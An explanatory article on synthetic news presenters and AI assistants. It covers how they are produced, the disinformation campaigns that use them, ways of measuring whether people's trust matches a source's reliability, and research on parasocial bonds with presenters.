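# Trust in AI presenters and assistants, and whether it matches their reliability

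## What is a synthetic presenter, and where do audiences meet one?

A synthetic presenter is a computer-generated face or voice that addresses an audience as a newsreader, host or expert would. It may read headlines on a broadcaster's channel, present a documentary, or talk to the camera in a short clip on a phone. News organisations have experimented with such figures since 2000, and in the past few years lifelike ones have become cheap enough for individuals to produce at home. AI assistants are related conversational systems that answer a user's questions by text, by voice or through an avatar (a computer-animated figure on screen). Both raise a practical worry because people judge a speaker partly by face, voice and bearing, and software can now supply these for any script, whether or not it is accurate.

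### How producers make one

In *AI-generated misinformation targets Singapore* (NUS School of Computing, 2026), Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, describes an automated pipeline that runs from script to voice to video to editing.

A person can write the script, or a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) can draft it from a prompt or from somebody else's article. A speech model then turns the text into sound. It can use a stock voice, or it can clone a particular person's voice by extracting the features that make it recognisable from a recording and generating new speech that shares them. Cloning needs little material. The Star's *Election deepfakes now 'dangerously accessible', says cyber consumer group* (2026) reports the Malaysia Cyber Consumer Association's estimate that a smartphone and a 15-second audio clip are enough to make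 a convincing fake video of an election candidate. The estimate comes from a campaign group, not a laboratory test, but it gives the order of magnitude.

Next, a video model takes a picture or footage of a face, real or invented, and produces frames in which the lips and head move in time with the audio. Editing adds the studio, captions and library footage. Mirage, a video-software company in New York, reports that it is fairly easy to generate a convincing person for ten seconds but much harder to reproduce the same person twenty minutes later, because the face gradually changes and the eyes stop matching the original.

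Tung thinks the capability has existed for some time and that only the access to it is new. In an interview the same school summarised under the title *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?*, Tung noted that the tools now run on an ordinary desktop computer, where safeguards built into an online platform don't apply.

### Invented people, copies and assistants

Some synthetic presenters don't depict a real person. Marcus Sterling, a news anchor who appeared on Mirage's channel in 2026, exists only in video files. Sterling has no career to lose and no past record that viewers could look up, so any authority the figure has must come from the immaculate suit, the desk and the delivery.

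Other presenters borrow a real person's reputation by copying them, sometimes with permission and sometimes by theft. Mirage's channel also showed generated versions of real guests, including the journalist Alex Konrad. Konrad (2026), in *I Went On An AI Show*, describes giving the company permission, supplying links to old interviews for source material and approving the script. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* mentions that the same reporter had earlier found 88 TikTok accounts using AI avatars of real journalists, without permission, to spread frightening falsehoods about kidnapped children. The Jack Ma videos that Tung discussed used the likeness of Alibaba's founder to spread falsehoods about Singapore, and drew more than a million views.

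An AI assistant differs from both because it responds to its user. Somebody can check a presenter's script before the broadcast, but an assistant composes each reply on the spot for one person, and usually nobody else reads it first. In return, the user can ask a follow-up question or demand a source. A staged exchange can look similar. When Sterling "interviewed" Konrad's avatar on air, both sides were performing an approved script, and Sterling stared blankly when the avatar made a joke. Mirage's chief executive, Gaurav Misra, told Konrad that the avatar is good at talking and less good at listening, because the company had not trained it to listen.

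### From Ananova to a 24-hour channel

The internet arm of Britain's Press Association launched Ananova, the first well-known synthetic newsreader, in April 2000. Ananova was an animated woman with green hair who read short bulletins online. Her voice was audibly artificial, and viewers were unlikely to mistake the character for a real person.

In November 2018 Xinhua, China's state news agency, introduced AI anchors with faces modelled on its own journalists, and it added a female anchor in 2019. Newer versions appear on YouTube and X, and Xinhua does not always label them clearly. Broadcasters elsewhere then launched their own anchors, including Sana and Lisa in India, Hermes in Greece, Fedha in Kuwait and Ni Zhen in Taiwan. In December 2023 an American startup, Channel 1, released a demonstration newscast with AI-generated anchors. The company also aimed to have AI make some of the decisions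 about which stories to run, according to IBTimes UK's *Channel 1 Unveils Its First Demo Episode With Fully AI-Generated News Anchors*.

On 20 October 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed viewers a synthetic presenter without telling them. The presenter, Aisha Gaban, appeared throughout an edition of the current-affairs series *Dispatches* about whether AI would take people's jobs, apparently reporting on location. At the end Gaban said "I don't exist" and, according to RTÉ's *Channel 4's Dispatches claims to be first British programme to use AI*, acknowledged that some of the audience might have guessed. Louisa Compton, the channel's head of news and current affairs, called it a stunt and said the channel would not make a habit of it, according to *Channel 4 Debuted Britain's First TV Program with an AI Presenter* (McQuarrie, 2025). The programme shows that a generated figure can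 present a full documentary, but it provides no count of how many people were fooled.

Mirage ran a longer and more open trial in the summer of 2026, streaming a simulated news channel on X for twenty-four hours with four generated anchors and more than 100 original segments. Mirage says the channel ran on a single machine, directed by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and cost about $50,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The company licensed stories and footage from a global newswire and did no reporting itself, so the software presented facts supplied by working journalists. Every frame carried a notice that AI had generated it.

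The automated checks that the company lists covered frozen frames, the match between sound and picture, the timing at the end of speech, and the rights to the footage, but not factual accuracy. People checked that, and Misra told Konrad that the number of errors in the draft scripts had surprised the team. Staff caught all but two. In one segment, a caption identified a woman at a protest as the President of the United States, and another segment gave somebody else's name to a retired shepherd who had turned to astronomy.

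Mirage says that more than 50,000 people tuned in live, while Konrad puts the cumulative audience at about 60,000. Both give an average viewing time of roughly one minute. Variety's *This AI Startup Made a 24-Hour AI News Channel. Who Wants This?* (2026) doubted that anyone wanted the channel. The short viewing time supports that doubt, although a minute is long enough to see a presenter's face and take in a headline.

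### Thirty TikTok accounts

On 13 July 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (formerly Channel NewsAsia) published an investigation titled *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*. It reports finding about 500 videos that made false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and had more than 3 million views in total.

Other outlets give a figure of more than 550 videos, and the two numbers are compatible. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) reports that at least 30 accounts posted more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026, and that nearly 90 per cent of them, or about 500, contained false or misleading content. CNA's journalists did all the counting and judged which videos were misleading, and the later reports repeat their findings without independently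 checking them.

CNA found that 98 per cent of the videos used female personas that were AI-generated, manipulated or copied. The News International's *98% of fake TikTok news anchors are AI, study finds* (2026) reported this as 98 per cent of presenters being AI-generated. That is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because CNA's category also includes altered or copied videos of real women.

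The scripts were in Mandarin and mixed fact with invention. One video falsely claimed that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had begged China and Indonesia in vain not to let a new shipping route bypass Singapore's port. Others cited real events, such as ExxonMobil's closure of a plant in Singapore or the opening of a free-trade port on the Chinese island of Hainan, as evidence that Singapore was in decline. The videos repeatedly claimed that Singapore's fortunes depended on China. Those about Malaysia blamed slow development on policies that sidelined the country's ethnic Chinese.

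The same scripts, voices and faces appeared on several accounts at similar times, so one producer, if there was only one, could look like many independent commentators. According to The News International, half of the accounts shared audio tracks, and distorted lip movements and stiff heads showed that the videos were fake.

The 550 videos drew three million views, or about 5,500 each, which is modest for TikTok. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication scholar at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that view counts measure reach and cannot show that anybody's mind changed. He also thought the operation didn't need to convince people outright, because repetition alone makes a claim feel familiar and therefore plausible. That effect is credible in general, but nobody has shown that it occurred in this audience.

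TikTok closed two sample accounts after CNA shared its findings with the platform. Thairath Online reports that the accounts had broken rules against deceptive behaviour, which cover manipulation, impersonation and spam. A synthetic face alone would therefore not have been grounds for closing them.

*AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a far larger operation, a coordinated network of channels with synthetic anchors, fabricated headlines and machine-written scripts about Russia's war in Ukraine. One of them, Expert News, told viewers on 2 January 2026 that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

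### Credibility, trust, reliance, provenance and disclosure

Writers on this subject often use these words loosely. Mirage's misnamed shepherd helps to pull them apart.

Credibility is how believable people judge a message, a speaker or an outlet to be. These judgements can differ, so a viewer might find the story of the shepherd plausible but the anchor wooden and the channel dubious. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* quotes the former reporter Karen Allen on people who exploit the credibility of journalists to push their own narratives. Its examples are mostly invented bylines on written articles, but an anchor's desk and a scrolling ticker can give a video the same borrowed credibility.

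Trust is the willingness to depend on a speaker or system that could let you down. The viewer who accepts the shepherd's name without looking it up takes a small risk of this kind. A newspaper editor might find the segment just as believable and still refuse to print the name unchecked, because a mistake would have worse consequences for the editor. A source that is right more often deserves more trust, and researchers use the term "calibration" for the match between trust and reliability.

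Reliance means believing, repeating or acting on what one is told. Someone who retold the story over dinner with the wrong name relied on the channel, and because the name was wrong, this was over-reliance. Whether viewers catch an error depends heavily on what they already know. Most people know what the President of the United States looks like, so they could dismiss Mirage's other error, in the caption, at a glance. Hardly anyone knows the name of a retired shepherd, so viewers were more likely to believe that smaller mistake.

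Provenance means who or what made a piece of content, and often several people and systems contribute. Newswire journalists gathered the shepherd's story, Mirage's system turned licensed material into a segment, people reviewed the draft, and a video model produced the face. This case is well documented, but the accounts still differ on a detail. Mirage says the voices came from its own audio software, whereas Konrad reports that the anchors' voices came from a Google model and only the guests' from Mirage's. For the TikTok network, the most important part of the provenance, the producer's identity, is missing.

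Disclosure means telling the audience about provenance, usually through a disclosure label, a notice that AI made or altered the content or is speaking to them. Some laws now require it. Mirage showed a notice on every frame, while Channel 4 disclosed only in the closing moments, after viewers had formed their impressions. Konrad credits Mirage's constant notice with preventing any serious misunderstanding, which is plausible, though there was no unlabelled broadcast to compare it with. The notice was the same during accurate segments as when the channel got the shepherd's name wrong.

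Viewers could not have told those segments apart by the anchors' manner either. Aisha Gaban presented a programme that journalists had researched, while the women on TikTok described a diplomatic mission that never took place. A convincing manner is not evidence that the script is true. It remains unclear how far audiences treat it as evidence, and whether telling them that the speaker is artificial improves their judgement.

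## What is the right amount of trust, and how is it measured?

Whether it is sensible or gullible to believe nine in ten of a channel's claims depends on how often the channel is right. Engineers faced this problem of matching trust to reliability in cockpits and control rooms long before AI-generated newsreaders became common, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed what makes people rely on machines too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some operators in paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

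Lee and See plot calibration, the match between trust and reliability, on a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, points above it represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that the attitude guides but does not fully determine. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a clerk may distrust a program but use it because the job requires it.

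Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. If somebody trusts an excellent system and a poor one almost equally, their trust has low resolution, even if it is about right on average. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function or a moment. A viewer of Mirage's channel with highly specific trust might have believed the gist of a story but doubted the name in the caption.

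### A presenter who is right 70 times in 100

Suppose a synthetic presenter makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true and 30 are false. Viewers believe 63 of the true claims and 24 of the false ones. These hypothetical numbers make it easy to compare the measures that researchers use.

The simplest measure sets acceptance against accuracy:

gap = share of claims believed − share of claims that are true

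Viewers believe 87 per cent of the claims and 70 per cent are true, so the gap is 17 points. A positive gap means viewers trust too much on average, and a negative gap means they trust too little. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses a related "calibration gap", which compares people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. The two measures differ if the model is overconfident.

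Averages can flatter. A viewer who drew 70 of the 100 claims by lot and believed those would have a gap of zero, but would typically believe 49 truths and 21 falsehoods, and so judge only 58 claims correctly. Discernment exposes this:

discernment = share of true claims believed − share of false claims believed

The viewers in the example believe 90 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, so their discernment is 10 percentage points, compared with zero for the viewer who draws lots.

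Many psychologists prefer a version from signal detection theory, which began with studies of how well observers pick out a signal from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply it to news. In their model each story lands somewhere on a scale of how true it seems. True stories land higher on average than false ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and a reader believes whatever falls above some threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

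d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that people believe, and F is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. For the viewers in the example, d′ is 1.28 − 0.84, or 0.44. A d′ of zero would mean that they could not tell true claims from false ones. Somebody who believed 99 per cent of true claims and 1 per cent of false ones would score 4.65.

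A companion measure, c, locates the threshold:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here c is −1.06, and the minus sign means that viewers believe readily. In this model the threshold can change while d′ stays the same, so someone who becomes suspicious of everything raises the threshold but gets no better at spotting falsehoods. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third quantity, "myside bias", the tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views more readily than claims that don't.

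### Why lower trust is not better calibration

Suppose the channel tries two disclosure labels on similar audiences. Label A makes viewers warier of everything the presenter says, while Label B makes them warier mainly of the false claims.

| | No label | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims believed, of 70 | 63 | 49 | 63 |
| False claims believed, of 30 | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| Acceptance | 87% | 67% | 72% |
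| Gap, in points | +17 | −3 | +2 |
| Discernment, in points | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.81 |
| Threshold, c | −1.06 | −0.39 | −0.38 |
| Correct judgements, of 100 | 69 | 61 | 84 |

Label A leaves viewers with eight fewer correct judgements than no label, because they reject six more falsehoods but also fourteen more truths. Label B moves the threshold by practically the same amount, but its viewers judge 84 claims correctly because they have also become better at telling which claims to doubt. Measuring only average trust would miss this difference, since both labels almost close the gap between trust and reliability.

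Lowering trust does not necessarily improve calibration. Label A makes viewers' average trust match the average reliability of the claims, but it does not make their trust depend more on whether each claim is true.

Measured by d′, the audience's judgement has deteriorated slightly, from 0.44 to 0.27, although the simple difference is still 10 points. This is because 10 points cover more distance near the end of a bell curve than near the middle. If Label A had only raised the threshold, belief in false claims would have fallen to about 53 per cent, not 60, by the time belief in true ones had fallen to 70 per cent. Whether this counts as a real loss of ability depends on how well the bell curves describe the audience.

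Label A could still be worth having if falsehoods do enough harm. With it, viewers believe six fewer falsehoods but also fourteen fewer truths, so it helps overall only if believing a falsehood is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as disbelieving a truth. That might be true during an epidemic. Above about 2.7 times, however, viewers would do better to believe nothing the presenter said, so the label is the best choice only in the narrow range between these two ratios.

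True statements that people reject deserve that weight because this error is common. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* summarises work by Gawronski, Lea Nahon and Nyx Ng, who concluded that people are quite good at telling true information from false, and that bias more often makes them doubt truths than believe falsehoods. Experiments are needed to show whether real labels behave like A or like B.

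### Appropriate reliance: switching and resisting

Discernment measures what people end up believing, regardless of how much the source influenced them. Someone may reject a false claim because they already knew better, or accept a true one that they would have believed anyway. To isolate the effect of AI advice, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again.

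They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whom the person was then relying on. Two situations remain. When the first answer is wrong and the advice right, the person should switch, and sticking is under-reliance. When the first answer is right and the advice wrong, the person should stick, and switching is over-reliance. Each situation has its own ratio:

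relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

For example, suppose a user first answers 20 questions wrong that an assistant gets right. If the user switches to the assistant's answer on 15 of them, their relative AI reliance is 0.75. Suppose the same user also starts out right on 10 questions that the assistant gets wrong, but keeps the right answer on only 4. Their relative self-reliance is then 0.40. This user usually accepts good advice but accepts bad advice too often. Someone who always followed the assistant would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never did would score the reverse.

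Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was generally 86 per cent accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was right exactly half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation switched to a correct one in 30 per cent of the relevant cases and resisted a wrong one in 72 per cent. Another group, who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted in the text, switched in 39 per cent of cases and resisted in 69 per cent, which was not significantly different from the first group's 72 per cent. The highlighting apparently helped people accept good advice without making them more likely to accept bad advice, though the gain only just reached statistical significance.

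Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance as a whole appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, which neither group achieved.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at judging the advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised this score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants became more inclined to follow the AI, but no better at noticing when it was wrong. They corrected wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40 per cent without.

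Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten scored people by whether they ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two looked at whether the AI's dominance over the user did good or harm. Two experiments that report rates of over-reliance may therefore be counting different events. If a person starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the first, older method counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' method excludes it.

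Other studies measure only how much people change their answers after seeing the AI's, not whether they were right to. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two such measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's. If a person guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is one half.

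These before-and-after measures all suit an AI assistant better than a newsreader, because they depend on people having an initial answer that they could change. A user who asks an assistant to check a calculation often has an answer in mind already, but someone watching a news item about a retired shepherd has no prior opinion about the shepherd's name. Discernment is therefore usually the more practical measure for broadcasts.

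### What a credibility rating leaves out

An easier way to measure trust is to ask people how believable or trustworthy they found a presenter, typically on a scale from one to seven, but the rating alone doesn't show whether they trust the presenter too much or too little. An average of 5.5 is too high if the channel is wrong half the time and perhaps too low if it is wrong once a year. An experiment in which a human and a synthetic presenter read the same script can show that the face changes the rating. But we can't tell which rating is closer to what the presenter deserves without knowing how reliable such scripts are.

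Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, the two groups gave the AI almost identical trust ratings (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), although one group switched to correct advice nine percentage points more often.

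People who trust automation highly can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. They suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Raees and Papangelis conclude more generally that expressions of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

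Asking viewers to rate each claim separately is a better measure, because researchers can then compare the average rating for true claims with the average for false ones. But Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) show in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that this comparison can also mislead. They modelled raters whose ability to tell true from false stayed constant, with the bell curves for true and false claims always one standard deviation apart. The averages differed by 1.00 when the raters used the whole seven-point scale, by 1.18 when they became stricter, and by 2.18 when they answered mostly with ones and sevens. A label that only made people give more extreme ratings could therefore appear to double their discernment.

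Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which uses only the order of the ratings. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It varied by only 0.019 across the three patterns of answering.

### Viewers rarely learn who was right

People can adjust their trust to a source's record if they find out what the record is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with a language-model assistant, which argued for right or wrong answers as the experimenters directed. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a previously helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and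 a previously unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the helpful assistant and 48 per cent for the unhelpful one, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the assistant's record made no difference in this case.

Assistants' users sometimes get such feedback in daily life, as when code fails to run or a train turns out not to stop on Sundays. For a question about history or a slow illness, the feedback may never come. Viewers of a broadcast are usually worse off, because they seldom act on the news in a way that would test it. Few of the people who heard on TikTok that Singapore's foreign minister had begged China for help could have checked the claim against anything in their own lives, and they could not question the presenter. Such viewers depend on another outlet to correct the error, and on happening to see the correction.

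Without feedback, people judge a source by whether it agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who received no feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on those reports. Accuracy did have some effect on how much the advice changed participants' confidence.

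Whether a source agrees with the viewer is a reasonable cue to its reliability if the viewer already knows the subject, but the cue is least useful to viewers who know little and most need it. If claims are yes-or-no and the viewer and the source make their mistakes independently, a viewer who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with an equally good source on 82 per cent of claims, but with a guessing source on only 50 per cent, a difference that is easy to notice. A viewer who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with the same two sources on 58 and 50 per cent of claims, and a viewer who knows nothing will agree with each on 50 per cent. Relying on agreement also lets a presenter earn trust by repeating what the audience already believes.

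Exposure to news does not reliably make up for this. Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, tested how well people in several countries could tell true statements from false ones, using statements for and against Russia. Reliance on newspapers was associated with higher sensitivity (d′), but reliance on television news was not. Better-informed people may choose newspapers, so the finding does not prove that either medium changes people's judgement.

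### When relying on a fallible source is sensible

People reasonably consult doctors and weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, but every measure so far counts belief in a false claim as a mistake. In the 100-claim example, a viewer who can't tell the presenter's true claims from the false ones would do best to believe all of them. That viewer would accept 30 falsehoods but make 70 correct judgements, one more than the unlabelled audience and nine more than the audience that saw Label A. Schemmer and colleagues accept the same reasoning for machines whose errors are random, saying that a person should follow whichever does better on average, the machine or their own judgement.

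Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this objection into a definition. They treat reliance as a probability:

reliance = Pr(the person follows the AI, given that the AI disagrees with the person's own judgement)

People trust an AI the right amount when they follow its advice as often as an ideally rational person would, given the same decisions and information and aiming for the highest expected payoff. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than that, so following a single piece of bad advice isn't enough to show it.

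Guo and colleagues divide the loss from poor decisions into two parts. Their baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own judgment, whichever is higher. Their benchmark is the score of a rational person who chooses case by case. Suppose the baseline is 70 points, the benchmark is 90, and real participants score 74. Suppose also that a rational person who had to follow the AI exactly as often as those participants, but could choose the best occasions, would score 86. Participants then lost 4 of the 20 points available above the baseline by following the AI at the wrong rate ("reliance loss"), and 12 by following it on the wrong occasions ("discrimination loss").

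They used the distinction to reinterpret earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from an American law-school entrance test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed its advice more often than was ideal, but this only slightly worsened their results. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so reducing their overall trust would barely have helped. In another experiment, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better by always following it.

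*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly distinguishes between judging people's reliance by its outcome and judging it by their strategy. It describes two hypothetical people who can both tell perfectly when an AI is right. Both score almost perfectly on the outcome of their reliance, but with the AI's help one has an expected accuracy of 82 per cent and the other only 55 per cent, because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

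The objection holds against anyone who treats each false belief as proof of excessive trust. A viewer who accepts a false claim has made an error, which is what "over-reliance" describes, but the decision to trust the source may still have been reasonable. That decision is reasonable only if the viewer has a fair idea of how reliable the source is, and viewers of a new synthetic channel may have only the anchor's suit and voice to judge by.

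The case for believing a presenter that is usually right also weakens when somebody chooses the errors. The network that CNA investigated mixed real events with invented ones, and a propagandist could use 70 harmless truths to make 30 falsehoods that matter more believable. If viewers cannot tell which is which, believing everything is better than believing nothing only when believing a falsehood does less than about 2.3 times the harm of missing a truth. Above that ratio, they are better off ignoring the presenter, even though it is right 70 per cent of the time.

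## Why do people feel they know a presenter, and does the feeling extend to artificial ones?

People who have watched the same newsreader for ten years often feel they know the newsreader, who has never heard of them. Researchers have studied this feeling since the 1950s, partly because audiences seem readier to believe people they feel they know. The question is whether synthetic presenters and AI assistants can also produce this feeling, and whether it leads people to believe them.

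### Intimacy at a distance

Horton and Wohl (1956), in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, named the feeling and described how broadcasters create it. A host looks into the lens, chats as though to one person and leaves pauses, which the viewer fills with a reply, silently or aloud. If the host returns every week, the viewer builds up a sense of shared history that the host knows nothing about. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme of the early 1950s whose unnamed hostess spoke to each male listener as if he were her sweetheart. The hostess was a scripted character, so audiences were forming bonds with fictional presenters decades before Ananova.

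AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* notes that the essay drew on observation of radio and television personalities, not on experiments. Later researchers split the idea in two. Parasocial interaction is the feeling, while watching, that a media figure is dealing with you personally, and a stranger in a one-minute clip can produce it. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond that lasts after the television is off. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, pooled four decades of research and found only a moderate correlation between the two.

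### How researchers measure it

The most widely used questionnaire comes from a study of television news, *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing* (Rubin, Perse and Powell, 1985). In it, 329 people used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed with 20 statements about a favourite newscaster. Some statements were about missing the newscaster during his or her holidays, feeling sorry when the newscaster made a mistake, and thinking of the newscaster as an old friend.

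Rubin and colleagues found that lonelier respondents had less contact with other people but did not report stronger bonds with newscasters, although the researchers had expected lonely people to use newscasters as substitute company. Tukachinsky and colleagues found no significant link between a lack of social contact or skill and parasocial relationships. The bond seems to come from ordinary sociability, so there is little reason to think that only isolated viewers form it.

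Missing a presenter who is on holiday is a sign of a relationship, however, and doesn't show much about what a viewer feels during the broadcast. Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn introduced a separate scale for that in *Horton and Wohl Revisited* (2011). Viewers report whether they felt, while watching, that the presenter was aware of them or reacted to them. A recorded presenter can do neither, so the scale measures an impression that viewers would reject if they stopped to think about it.

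Hartmann and Goldhoorn showed 198 people a clip in which the presenter either faced the camera or stood turned to one side. Viewers had a stronger sense of interacting with the presenter when the presenter faced them. The sense was also stronger in viewers who found the presenter attractive or were good at imagining other people's points of view. Viewers who felt it more strongly also enjoyed the experience more and felt more obliged to observe social norms towards the presenter.

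Facing the audience also worked in drama. In the political series *House of Cards*, the main character sometimes turns to the camera and confides in the audience. *The Differential Effects of Direct Address on Parasocial Experience and Identification* compared clips with and without these asides, and the results supported a distinction between feeling that a character is talking to you and imagining that you are the character. *Ursachen und Effekte Parasozialer Interaktionen im Rezeptionsprozess*, a German study of a television crime show, found that viewers with stronger parasocial interaction were less aware that they were watching through a medium.

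These triggers are easy to build into a synthetic presenter. A video model can keep a generated face turned to the lens for as long as the producer likes and make it as attractive as the producer wants. The women in the TikTok videos about Singapore could therefore give viewers the impression of personal attention without a real person looking into a camera.

### From bond to belief

A bond with a presenter could raise the presenter's credibility in several ways. A familiar presenter is predictable, and people often take familiarity as a sign of safety. People also tend to see somebody they like as honest and competent. A presenter who appears to pay attention to the viewer may seem to have the viewer's interests at heart. AURA Lab gives the example of a long-time viewer who talks back to a nightly news anchor and trusts the anchor's account of events more than a stranger's.

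Tukachinsky and colleagues found that parasocial relationships correlate strongly with persuasion. *Parasocial relations can enhance social media influencers’ persuasive power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2022) describes research in which followers with stronger bonds to influencers found them more credible.

Such correlations would also appear if credibility created the bond. Viewers have a good reason to keep watching a newsreader they find accurate, and attachment may grow with the hours of watching. Similarity could also produce both the bond and the credibility. Tukachinsky and colleagues also found that people had stronger bonds with media figures they saw as like themselves, and a viewer might both like and believe a presenter because they share politics.

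In *Does the experience of parasocial interaction enhance persuasiveness of video public service messages?*, Rosaen, Dibble and Hartmann (2019) tested whether the feeling itself persuades viewers. Their experiment, with 465 people and three short health videos, again varied whether the presenter turned towards the viewer. Turning towards the viewer raised parasocial interaction, but it had no significant effect on how persuasive viewers found the message or on their attitude to the recommended behaviour, and only a borderline effect on how obliged they felt to comply.

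Yet viewers who reported more parasocial interaction were also more persuaded on every measure. Rosaen and colleagues found a statistically significant "indirect effect", in which facing the camera increases the feeling of interaction and that feeling is associated with persuasion. Random assignment shows only that facing the camera increases the feeling, not that the feeling persuades. Viewers who already cared about the health topic might both feel more personally addressed and agree more with the message, whichever way the presenter faced.

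The experiment is the best evidence here on cause and effect, and it suggests that a direct gaze doesn't make a message much more convincing. It could have missed a small effect, and a few minutes with a stranger can't reproduce a bond that took years to form. That longer bond is hard to study because researchers can't randomly assign people to watch the same newsreader for years.

Viewers may also have good reason to trust a newsreader who has been on air for ten years. They have seen the programme's corrections and would probably have heard about any scandal, so familiarity is some evidence of reliability. This does not hold for a copy of the newsreader's face. The TikTok accounts that used avatars of real journalists could benefit from the bonds viewers had formed with those journalists, but the journalists' accuracy was no guide to the accuracy of the avatars' claims.

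### Do people treat computers as people?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, argued that people respond socially to computers as they do to one another, a claim that became known as "computers are social actors". They thought these responses were automatic, because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and didn't require people to believe that the machine was a person. *Talking body* summarises some of the early experiments, in which people preferred computers that flattered them, rated a computer more highly when it was labelled a teammate, and applied gender stereotypes to computers.

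The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. If an interviewer asks "How did I do?", people usually answer more kindly than they would to a third party. In 1994 Nass and colleagues reported the same pattern with a desktop computer that gave students a short lesson and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who evaluated the lesson on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in another room gave 4.5, with only ten students in each group. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) extended the finding to computers with voices.

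Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 procedure with 132 participants, using the original scripts. Both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7. Given sampling error, there could still be a small politeness effect of up to roughly a third of a standard deviation, but the original difference was about one and a half standard deviations.

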